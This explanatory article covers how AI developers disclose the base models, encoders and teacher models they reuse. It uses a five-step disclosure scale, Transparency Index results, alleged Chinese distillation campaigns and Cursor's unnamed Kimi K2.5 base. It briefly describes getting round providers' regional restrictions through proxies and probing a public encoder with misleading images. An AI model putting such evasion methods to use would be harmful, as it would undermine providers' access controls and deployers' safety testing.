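# How AI developers disclose the weights, encoders and teacher models they reuse

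## What one AI model can take from another, and where it is recorded

Few developers now build an AI model entirely from scratch. Training a large one takes a lot of data and computing power, and millions of finished models are already available online. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, listed 3,265,679 on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely models are related. Developers often take one of these models, change it, add parts from elsewhere and release the result under a new name, with or without saying where the parts came from.

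When a developer discloses which weights, encoders and teacher models it reused, a company that deploys the resulting model can work out which of the original safety tests still hold and which it has to rerun. A person harmed by the product can find out which firm made the defective part. And when someone discovers a flaw in a widely reused component, engineers can look up the other models that contain it.

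Suppose a firm, D, sells an assistant that gives repair advice when a customer photographs a broken washing machine and types a question. D's engineers started from a language model that company A had published. To handle the photographs, they attached an image encoder from company B, a separate network that turns pictures into numbers a language model can use. They then put 50,000 repair questions to company C's commercial chatbot, saved the answers, threw out 6,000 faulty ones and trained their assistant on the rest.

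### Weights and base models

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The weights are stored in large tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by its table *W* and passes on *Wx* with some further processing. The code for this is short and similar across many models, so someone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model.

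*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways one model or dataset can shape another into 13 kinds. It leaves out the reuse of a model's architecture alone, for lack of evidence that this affects the later model's output.

The term "base model" has two senses. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it means the product of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text or images. In discussions of reuse, it means whatever existing model a developer starts from, even one that already works as a chatbot. A's model is D's base model in this wider sense, and D's assistant is a derived model.

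### Routes that copy weights

In fine-tuning, a developer loads the existing weights and trains them further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The resulting weights are *W* + Δ*W*, where *W* is the earlier model's weights and only the change Δ*W* is new. Continued pretraining works the same way but uses far more text, say several billion words of appliance manuals, and comes before the tuning for a particular task. It changes the weights more. There is no agreed point at which an altered model stops being a version of the earlier one.

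A form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources leaves *W* unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The developer trains two thin tables, *U* and *V*, whose product is Δ*W*. A full Δ*W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. The training runs in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass down chains of models, updated adapters of this width and left the base model unchanged. An adapter released by itself is useless without its base model, so its origin is hard to hide, but once a developer adds it into *W*, the result looks like any other complete model.

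Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model of seven billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Each weight then has only sixteen possible values, usually with a scaling factor for each block of weights. Quantization doesn't require further training, but it slightly changes nearly every stored number. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) puts the rounding error at roughly 0.1 to 0.3% per cycle for one procedure that repeatedly unpacked a compressed model, added an adapter and compressed it again.

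Compression has also brought in a new group of suppliers. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. If D took A's model from one of these organisations, its name belongs in the record too.

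Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often without further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the corresponding weights in each model. Another subtracts the weights of the shared base model from those of each fine-tuned version, then adds the differences to the base. Combining a model tuned for Spanish with one tuned for repair advice this way might produce a model that does both. These methods need weight tables of the same shape and tend to work best when the models share an ancestor. The merged model uses weights from every parent but may not contain any of them unchanged.

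Attaching an encoder is different because the copied part stays whole. B's encoder cuts a photograph into small squares and produces a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network, which D has to train, converts these lists into the form in which A's language model receives words. D may freeze the encoder's weights or train them along with the rest. A real example is Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traces to Google's image encoder SigLIP2 and Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Specialists have no settled term for this route. The 2026 study files the link under "merging", although the encoder and the language model sit side by side and nobody averages their weights. The nearest category in Hong and colleagues' scheme is "model collaboration", which includes feeding one model's numerical output into another.

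### Distillation, which copies behaviour

D took outputs from company C's model, not weights. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods, distinguishes an older technical sense of the term from a looser current one. In the older sense, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training reduces the sum of *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)) over all words, which is zero when the two agree exactly. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. In the looser sense, the student trains on text the teacher has produced, which a paying chatbot customer can collect.

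The teacher and the base model can come from different companies. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher for smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The students started from Qwen or Llama weights and learned R1's manner of reasoning. A form with space for only one parent model would omit either the base model or the teacher.

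The line between distillation and ordinary use of machine-made data is unclear. Hong and colleagues use "distillation" only for training that explicitly aims to mimic the teacher. In mapping 15 model families, they applied the term only where the developers had used it themselves, and labelled other machine-made examples "data generation". D's developer could therefore truthfully describe C's answers as "synthetic data" without mentioning a teacher.

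Models very commonly influence other models through training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reads papers, model pages and code to reconstruct what a model depends on. For four well-documented releases, the system found 1,654 verified links. Only 28 of these passed one model's weights into another, while 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, mostly by other models. The counts do not measure importance, since one transfer of weights can carry over an entire model. But many of the data operations leave little or no trace in the finished weights, and outsiders can hardly recover them unless the developer discloses them.

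### What a full disclosure would list

For the repair assistant, a complete record might look like this (all names and details are invented).

| Component | Exact version | Licence | What D changed | Safety tests D reran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, company A | A-Chat 7B, March 2026 release | A's own licence; commercial use allowed with attribution | Fine-tuned all weights on 44,000 repair answers | Refusal of dangerous requests; advice on gas and mains electricity |
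| Image encoder, company B | B-Vision 2, 400 million weights | Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence | Nothing; trained a new connecting network | Response to instructions hidden in photographs |
| Teacher model, company C | C-Pro, as available 4–19 May 2026 | C's terms of service, including any limits on training with its outputs | Took no weights; discarded 6,000 faulty answers before training | Search of the remaining answers for unsafe advice |

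The last column is there because a derived model may or may not behave like its parent. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which adapted models inherited security weaknesses and social biases, but a test result for A-Chat may not hold for a model whose weights D has since changed.

Now suppose D's website has only the phrase "built on open-source technology". A reader learns that something came from outside, but not which model or version it was, what D did to it or whether anyone tested it afterwards. The phrase does not cover C's chatbot, which is not open and which D did not, strictly, build on. It may even be wrong about A, because an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, subject to a licence, but under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Longpre and colleagues apply, an open-source model must also come with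 sufficiently detailed information about its training data. In 2025, downloads of models that were only open-weight overtook downloads of open-source models for the first time.

Licence terms can also reach D through several intermediate models or datasets. Adhikesaven and colleagues give the example of SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model whose model card lists the mathematical dataset FineMath as a source. FineMath was filtered with a classifier trained on quality ratings from Meta's Llama 3. Meta's licence forbids using Llama 3's outputs to improve other large language models, and it is an open question whether that covers ratings used this indirectly. D's record need not document every such chain. Under the approach of Hong and colleagues, it could list D's direct sources and refer to the records of A, B and C for the rest, which works only if those records exist.

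### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

Developers who publish this information put it in several kinds of document. A model card, a format researchers proposed in 2018, briefly describes one model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. A system card also covers the product around the model, including filters and other safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, much of which cover safety tests, while Google relies mainly on model cards. A technical report resembles a research paper and describes how the developer trained the model, so it is a natural place to look for a base model or a teacher. Hugging Face also has a field on each model's page for naming the base model,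 and some developers issue an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components.

Model documentation has no fixed form. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents of five leading models, and found 947 different section titles. Its scoring scheme, which is weighted towards safety, gives "model dependencies" one point out of a hundred. That looks low, given that the safety results may be those of a parent model.

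The facts are also scattered across papers and code. DR Tulu is a research assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that, in the main text of its paper, the developers attribute their training data to OpenAI's models. An appendix mentions data from another tool, and only that tool's code shows that it uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two are not strictly comparable because the team had revised the questions and changed the list of companies. One question covers model dependencies, and to earn the point a developer has to name the models it used and the method of derivation. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied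 24 of the questions to the pre-training of 41 open models. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 lost the dependencies point that OLMo 2 had earned, though both scored 17 in total. Yet OLMo 3 has the largest of the 15 maps that Hong and colleagues drew, with 681 components, so a yes-or-no mark is a rather coarse measure of how developers disclose dependencies.

### A five-step scale

Developers refer to the same model at very different levels of detail. Adhikesaven and colleagues found papers that named "Olmo 3 32B" where the code pointed to one particular file, and cases in which only outside evidence could settle which of two dated releases a developer had meant. A scale of five steps captures these differences. For company A's model, D's disclosure could stand at any of them:

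1. Nothing. D presents the assistant as its own and mentions no other model.
2. "An existing model". D acknowledges a starting point but does not identify it.
3. Family named. D writes "based on A-Chat", a name that may cover a dozen models of different sizes and dates.
4. Exact version named. D writes "A-Chat 7B, March 2026 release".
5. Exact version named, with a cryptographic hash and a list of changes.

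A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single digit in the file almost certainly changes the string. Because a publisher can replace a file and keep its name, step 4 leaves some doubt about the file's identity, which the hash removes. But the hash shows only whether two files are identical. D's fine-tuned weights will not match A's, so the list of changes has to account for the difference.

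The scale applies to each component separately. "Built on open-source technology" puts D at step 2 for the language model and at step 1 for the teacher. Some laws require little more than this. AB 2013, California's law on training-data transparency, requires a developer to disclose whether it used synthetic data, but Hong and colleagues point out that the developer does not have to disclose exactly which source the data came from.

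D cannot reach step 5 for the teacher. C keeps the teacher's weights on its own servers, so D has no file to hash, and C can change the model without changing its name. D can at most give the name and the dates of use, publish a hash of the 50,000 saved answers, and note the 6,000 it threw away.

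## How AI labs' own documents name base models, encoders and teachers

DeepSeek has named the exact model it used as the starting point for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It says R1 was "trained on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base", an earlier model of its own. The statement appears in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, where Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) collects the company's statements for the Transparency Index. This disclosure is step 4 on the five-step scale. R1 reads only text, so it needs no encoder.

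DeepSeek was less exact about R1's teachers. Before the main stage of training, in which R1 learned by trial and error, the company fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples, partly to make the answers readable. Some of these came from R1-Zero, a related experimental model, and human annotators cleaned them up. DeepSeek also tried "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers", but didn't name the models in that passage. R1-Zero is therefore at step 4 and the other models are at step 2, although Stanford CRFM notes that DeepSeek's later paper in *Nature* explains V3's role.

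DeepSeek says that it pre-trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Any developer that has crawled the web since chatbots became popular probably has unintended teachers like this too. Nobody can list them by version, so a complete record could at most give the dates of the crawl.

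Meta named both an encoder and a teacher for Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the company's documents, Meta used an updated image encoder "based on MetaCLIP" and trained it separately against a frozen Llama model so that its output would suit the language model. MetaCLIP is a family of encoders, so this disclosure reaches step 3. Meta distilled the two models it released, Scout and Maverick, from a teacher called Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth is a specific model, so naming it reaches step 4, but Meta had only previewed it, and outsiders had no weights to compare with those of Scout and Maverick.

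This information is easy to miss. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes a passage on training data in which Meta lists public data, licensed data and material from its own products, but doesn't mention Behemoth. A technical report would be the natural place to look for both facts, but Meta did not publish one for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. Meta did publish the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* for a later model, but its abstract describes tests for catastrophic risks and a profile of the model's behaviour rather than how Meta built it.

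In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's answers for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, are "Not disclosed" for model dependencies, sources of synthetic data and purposes of synthetic data. o3 accepts images, but the scorers found only limited information about its components and no named encoder. The sentence on training data in OpenAI's system card covers public information, partners' data and whatever "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", but doesn't mention data generated by models. o3's base model, encoder and teachers are all at step 1.

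Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar sentence, which ends with "data we generated internally at Anthropic". That phrase could mean text that staff wrote, text that earlier Claude models produced, or both. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that the Index team gave Anthropic the point for describing how it acquires data, but the team denied OpenAI the same point for wording that is hardly vaguer.

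Anthropic has since published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish such a summary of their training data on an official template. Under "Model dependencies" Anthropic wrote "Not applicable". The template also has a space for naming the general-purpose models that produced any synthetic data, if those models are on the market. There Anthropic listed only types of model, namely speech-to-text, large language and vision-language models. It added that some data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, and said elsewhere that it may use data from employees' work with internal versions. Anthropic thus acknowledged teachers without identifying any, which is step 2. In its assessment *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the part on synthetic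 and other data about 26 out of 100 for clarity and 31 for completeness.

"Not applicable" is hard to place on the scale. It could mean that Anthropic trained Opus 5 from random starting weights, or only that Opus 5 does not derive from another company's model or from one already on sale. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) also answered "N/A" for its open model Apertus 1.5, on a form that covers four models. Two are "Instruct" versions, which developers normally make by fine-tuning the plain versions, and the form lists those too. So at least one developer seems to have understood the field as covering only models from outside the release. A company that deploys Opus 5 cannot tell from the answer whether any safety result for an earlier Claude still applies.

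AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* also lists models that in AIAL's view require a public summary but for which it could not find one. They include Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Mistral's Devstral Small and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Model cards do not supply the missing information. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European policy group, complained that OpenAI and Google had offered only very brief descriptions of training data in the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

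### What the Transparency Index measured

Developers publish such different documents that their wording is difficult to compare directly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compiled by Wan and colleagues, applies the same 100 questions to each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Of the 23 companies the team contacted, seven (30%) agreed to write and submit their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Nvidia was among those that declined. The team compiled reports on six more companies from public material, with some help from an AI search agent. Two team members scored each answer separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

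A developer can earn the point for model dependencies either by naming the models it used or by declaring that its model depends on no other. The team's sample answer, "a fine tune of Camel-70B", includes a name and a size but no release date.

Seven of the 13 companies passed. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four questions about the model itself, so the seven must be AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. This was Anthropic's only point on those four questions.

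All five companies with an open-weight flagship passed, compared with two of the eight with a closed one. This is roughly as expected, because outsiders can download open weights and compare them with other models, which makes an omission riskier. Mistral's 2024 entry covered the open-weight Mistral 7B, and its 2025 entry covered the closed Mistral Medium 3. Its total score fell from 55 to 18 between the two.

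Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high overall as those that did not, partly because they could add previously unpublished facts. The difference nearly disappeared on dependencies, where four of the seven self-reporting companies passed, as did three of the other six. Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored zero on dependencies even though they could answer in their own words.

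Two further questions concern synthetic data. A developer has to name its five largest sources, meaning the models that generated the data, and state the main purpose of each. DeepSeek earned both points and OpenAI earned neither. Results for several other companies follow from their published totals for data acquisition, the group that includes both questions. IBM earned all 12 points in the group, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. Alibaba earned two, which must be the points for synthetic data, because DeepSeek passed every question in the group that Alibaba passed and earned only those two points.

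The fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, is weak evidence about lineage. The team kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and it deliberately made several harder. The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, though IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Fewer companies than before describe their stages of training. This matters more for lineage, because such a description would show when another model's weights or outputs were used. Meta is one of the companies that stopped providing it.

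The table lists the wording, if any, that eight developers used, alongside their Index results. A lost point alone does not show which step of the scale a developer belongs on, because a developer can lose it for vague disclosure as well as for none.

| Developer and model | Starting weights | Encoder | Teacher or synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (2025) | "Not disclosed" (step 1) | None named, though o3 accepts images (step 1) | "Not disclosed" (step 1) |
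| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | "Not applicable" (no step) | None named, though the training data includes images (step 1) | "large language models" and unreleased Anthropic models (step 2) |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | No Index point | Accepts images, audio and video; no Index point for basic properties, including components | 4 of 12 Index points for data acquisition |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Index point for dependencies | "based on MetaCLIP" (step 3) | Llama 4 Behemoth (step 4) |
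| xAI, Grok 3 (2025) | No Index point | Accepts only text | No Index points |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (2025) | Index point for dependencies | Accepts only text | Both Index points for synthetic data |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | "trained on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base" (step 4) | Accepts only text | R1-Zero (step 4); other "models" (step 2) |
| Mistral, Medium 3 (2025) | No Index point | Accepts images; no Index point for basic properties, including components | No Index points |

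A developer that scores 1 on a step in the table may have had nothing to disclose. A lab that trained its own encoder from scratch and never mentioned it would get the same score as one that took a competitor's encoder without saying so. Readers could tell the two apart only if the first lab said it had reused nothing.

### Teachers that the developers did not name

In the wording quoted so far, no developer names a competitor's model as a teacher it chose. American companies and officials allege that several Chinese developers used competitors' models as teachers. In April 2026 the White House promised to help American developers share information and detect unauthorised extraction of their models. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major US response to complaints from Silicon Valley that China was piggybacking on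 its success.

In July the Chinese commerce ministry made the same charge against US companies. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". The ministry prefaced the claim with "it is understood", and the quoted sentence identifies no company, model or date.

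The American accusations became much more specific in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

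The six companies allegedly sent their requests through ordinary developer access, cloud providers and resellers whose systems obscure customer details. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used a grey market of "transfer stations", which are proxies that get around the American companies' regional restrictions. When one route was blocked, automated systems switched to another.

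The agencies name the teachers of some models. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. StepFun allegedly improved the coding of Step 4 with several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The list for Alibaba includes "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet" without version numbers, which is only step 3.

The agencies list a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them are too recent to have taught the original versions. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Open Future, and Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data that included web data from March 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek built it on V3, which is older. The agencies may mean later updates released under the same names. If so, they have named the students only at step 3, and a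 company that has downloaded R1 cannot tell whether the accusation concerns its copy.

The advisory also mixes different kinds of use. Moonshot's alleged teachers include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot would not have needed a proxy to use it. In the entry for MiniMax, the agencies include the company's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check MiniMax's own software. That may have broken Anthropic's terms, but Claude was a teacher only if MiniMax also trained a model on the results.

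The agencies argue, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. But billions of tokens are few by pre-training standards. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion is less than 0.1% of that. Even so, a small collection of a rival's best answers could matter a great deal, since DeepSeek reports that a few thousand examples were enough to prepare V3-Base for R1's main training.

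To settle the question, one would need to know what the companies did with the answers they collected. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but contain no sample exchanges, account records or comparisons of the finished models, so outsiders cannot currently verify the attribution. The agencies may well have such evidence, and the American companies have their own logs.

DeepSeek's denial does not address most of the accusation, so both could be true. In the statement Stanford CRFM quotes, the company says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown" phase, the last part of pre-training. But the skills the agencies list include drafts of step-by-step reasoning and supervised fine-tuning, which usually come after pre-training, and the alleged teachers include models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

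Chinese and American developers have documented cases of reusing each other's models. DeepSeek openly used R1 to teach student models that started from Meta's Llama weights. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B contains Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the American company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without naming the Chinese model it is based on, Kimi K2.5. The Nvidia and Cursor cases do not confirm the ministry's claim, because they involve copied weights and the claim is about distillation.

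The ministry's claim would be difficult to check. Alibaba and DeepSeek release the weights of their flagship models, so an American company can run them on its own computers without leaving account records with the Chinese developer. Depending on the licence, this use might also be allowed. Even if the claim is true, the company's only fault could therefore be failing to name the model in its model card.

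One of the agencies' recommendations would make it more harmful to leave out the teacher's name. They advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' responses subtly, to make them less useful as training data. If the resulting student is then released as an open-weight model with no named teacher, a firm elsewhere could build on it and inherit the defects with no way of learning where they came from.

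### Would a name and version give too much away?

According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer to 27 of the Index's 100 questions, calling the information proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google withheld answers to 30 and sometimes explained why. These reasons mostly concern training data, computing power and architecture. They may or may not justify withholding only the name and version of a base model, an encoder or a teacher.

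Google's trade-secret argument is that rivals could work out its methods by combining a figure for total computation with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data. The name of an unreleased in-house base model would add almost nothing to what they could work out. Naming an open-weight base reveals more. If the repair-assistant firm D names A-Chat 7B, a competitor immediately learns the size and architecture of D's product, but not the part of the work that D did itself, including which 44,000 answers it trained on and how it chose them.

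The Index results also count against the trade-secret argument, at least in its general form. Anthropic earned the point for disclosing dependencies even though it withheld much else on competitive grounds. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, earned it too. IBM earned nearly every point and even disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build. But IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which have reasons to reward disclosure, so their experience may not apply to labs competing to have the most capable model.

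Google also has a security reason for withholding its data sources, since attackers who know them could plant corrupted text there. Knowing the name of a closed teacher gives an attacker no comparable opportunity. But someone who knows that D uses B-Vision 2, a public encoder, can download it, search for images that mislead it and try them on D's assistant. The security argument therefore has some force for open components, although D's customers need the same name to find out whether a published flaw affects them.

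Wan and colleagues observe that copyright litigation discourages developers from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The risk of litigation is a much weaker reason to withhold the name and version of a reused model, since these don't reveal which books or websites were used in training. But a developer's lawyers might reasonably worry that they could lead a claimant to a base model or teacher whose own training data is already in dispute.

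The strongest reason for not naming a teacher model is licence exposure, because a developer that trained on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms would admit the breach by naming the teacher. A developer can be exposed without having dealt with the rival directly, as the Llama 3 ratings behind SmolLM3's mathematical data illustrate. But this reason most benefits the developers with the most to answer for, so it is a poor basis for a general exemption from disclosure. Withholding the name also carries a legal risk, since some licences require attribution.

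Commercial embarrassment also remains a possible reason for not naming a teacher model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If they are right about the distillation, naming the teacher would have changed how investors and competitors understood that figure. Naming a teacher can hurt a company more when its reputation depends on having built a model cheaply or independently.

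Some companies gave the Index team reasons for not reporting that hardly apply to a reused model's name and version. One said it was too busy to prepare a report, but a developer that keeps ordinary records can supply a name and version in one line. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

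A contract with a supplier is a more serious obstacle, since a developer may have promised to keep the supplier's identity confidential. The Index team generally awards the point in such cases if the developer makes this obligation clear. For a teacher, the developer would have to state that one exists and that a contract prevents naming it. That is still only step 2, but a customer would know to ask for the name under a confidentiality agreement.

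## Cursor's Composer 2, launched without naming Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It said in its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, that the improvements "come from our first continued pretraining run", and used almost the same phrase in a notice on its user forum. Continued pretraining has to start from an existing model, but Cursor didn't name one. A reader who knew the term could work out that there was a starting model, but not that another company had built it, so this disclosure is step 2 on the five-step scale at best. Cursor had launched the first Composer in a similar way in October 2025. The passage that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted from that announcement gives the architecture and the training method but no base model.

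### The identifier in the traffic

A developer who posts as Fynn found Kimi K2.5's name within hours of the launch. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent the editor's requests through a proxy, a program that relays and records network traffic. One request contained the model's internal identifier, accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast, in which "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5.

| Part | Likely meaning |
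|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere | The account of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor |
| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with "p" for the decimal point |
| rl | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error |
| 0317 | Probably 17 March, two days before the launch |
| s515 | An internal version tag |
| fast | The faster of the model's two variants, which Cursor made the default |

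The identifier wasn't conclusive, because Cursor could have chosen any name. Moonshot soon had further evidence. According to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, wrote that Composer 2's tokenizer was "identical to our Kimi tokenizer". The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, isn't conclusive either, because a developer can borrow one without borrowing any weights. Du still thought Composer 2 was almost certainly a fine-tuned Kimi, and asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees. Du later deleted the post.

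Luck played a part in the discovery. Fynn said Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and the company quickly blocked it for Composer 2 too. If it had done so before the launch, outsiders would have had to rely on clues like the tokenizer, since they had no Composer 2 weights to compare with Kimi's.

Cursor confirmed the finding on 20 March. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base", in a post reproduced in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promised to do better with the next model. Cursor later edited the launch post to add a sentence about its technical report, but did not add Kimi's name.

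Moonshot changed its tone too. Its official account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (Willison, 2026). That answers Du's complaint about permission but doesn't address whether Cursor should have told its users.

Cursor gave no reason for the omission, but press reports offer plausible guesses. VentureBeat suggests two: investors had valued the company at nearly $30 billion as a research lab, and some customers might object to a Chinese base model, a concern that later led to a congressional inquiry. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also suggests that Cursor was reluctant to admit it couldn't build a frontier model alone.

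### A quarter of the compute

Robinson also wrote that only about a quarter of the compute (the total amount of calculation in training) used for the final model came from the base. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. Sanger's phrase "a 4x scale-up" fits this if it refers to the total, which would be about four times Moonshot's amount.

Outsiders can't check the figure because Cursor hasn't published the amounts behind it. It is also unclear what Cursor counted as the base. Moonshot made K2.5 by further training the earlier Kimi K2. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, K2 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. If Robinson counted only the second stage, including the first would raise the base's share from 25% to about 40%.

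For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor seems to have counted the compute used to train both K2 and K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives Cursor's own share of the compute as 85%, and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that splits the rest equally between K2 and K2.5. Composer 2 and 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights, but the base's stated share fell from about 25% to 15% because Cursor used more compute for its own training. The share would have fallen just as much if the extra training had not improved the model.

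A compute share measures the effort that went into training, but not how far the weights moved from their starting values or which behaviours survived. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at a task, and one of Composer's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a score. The resulting changes to the weights can be small. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the weight changes at each step compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". A full copy of the model's 1.04 trillion weights would take more than 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Small steps can add up, and the continued pretraining also changed the weights, but the report gives no measure of the total change.

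Safety training usually takes up only a small part of a model's compute, so we can infer even less about it from the share. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot says it released "post-trained checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved after the later stages of training. Any caution Moonshot had trained into K2.5 was therefore present when Cursor started. Cursor's own training could have preserved, weakened or replaced it, and only tests of the finished model would show which.

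Leaving out the base model also gave a false impression of what Composer 2 might know. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg at launch that Cursor had trained the model exclusively on code and that it wouldn't be able to write poems. That may roughly describe Cursor's part of the training, but Cursor started with a general-purpose model trained on trillions of tokens of text and images. A customer's security team that believed Sanger's statement might reasonably have skipped tests for dangerous knowledge outside programming.

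### Whether the licence required the name

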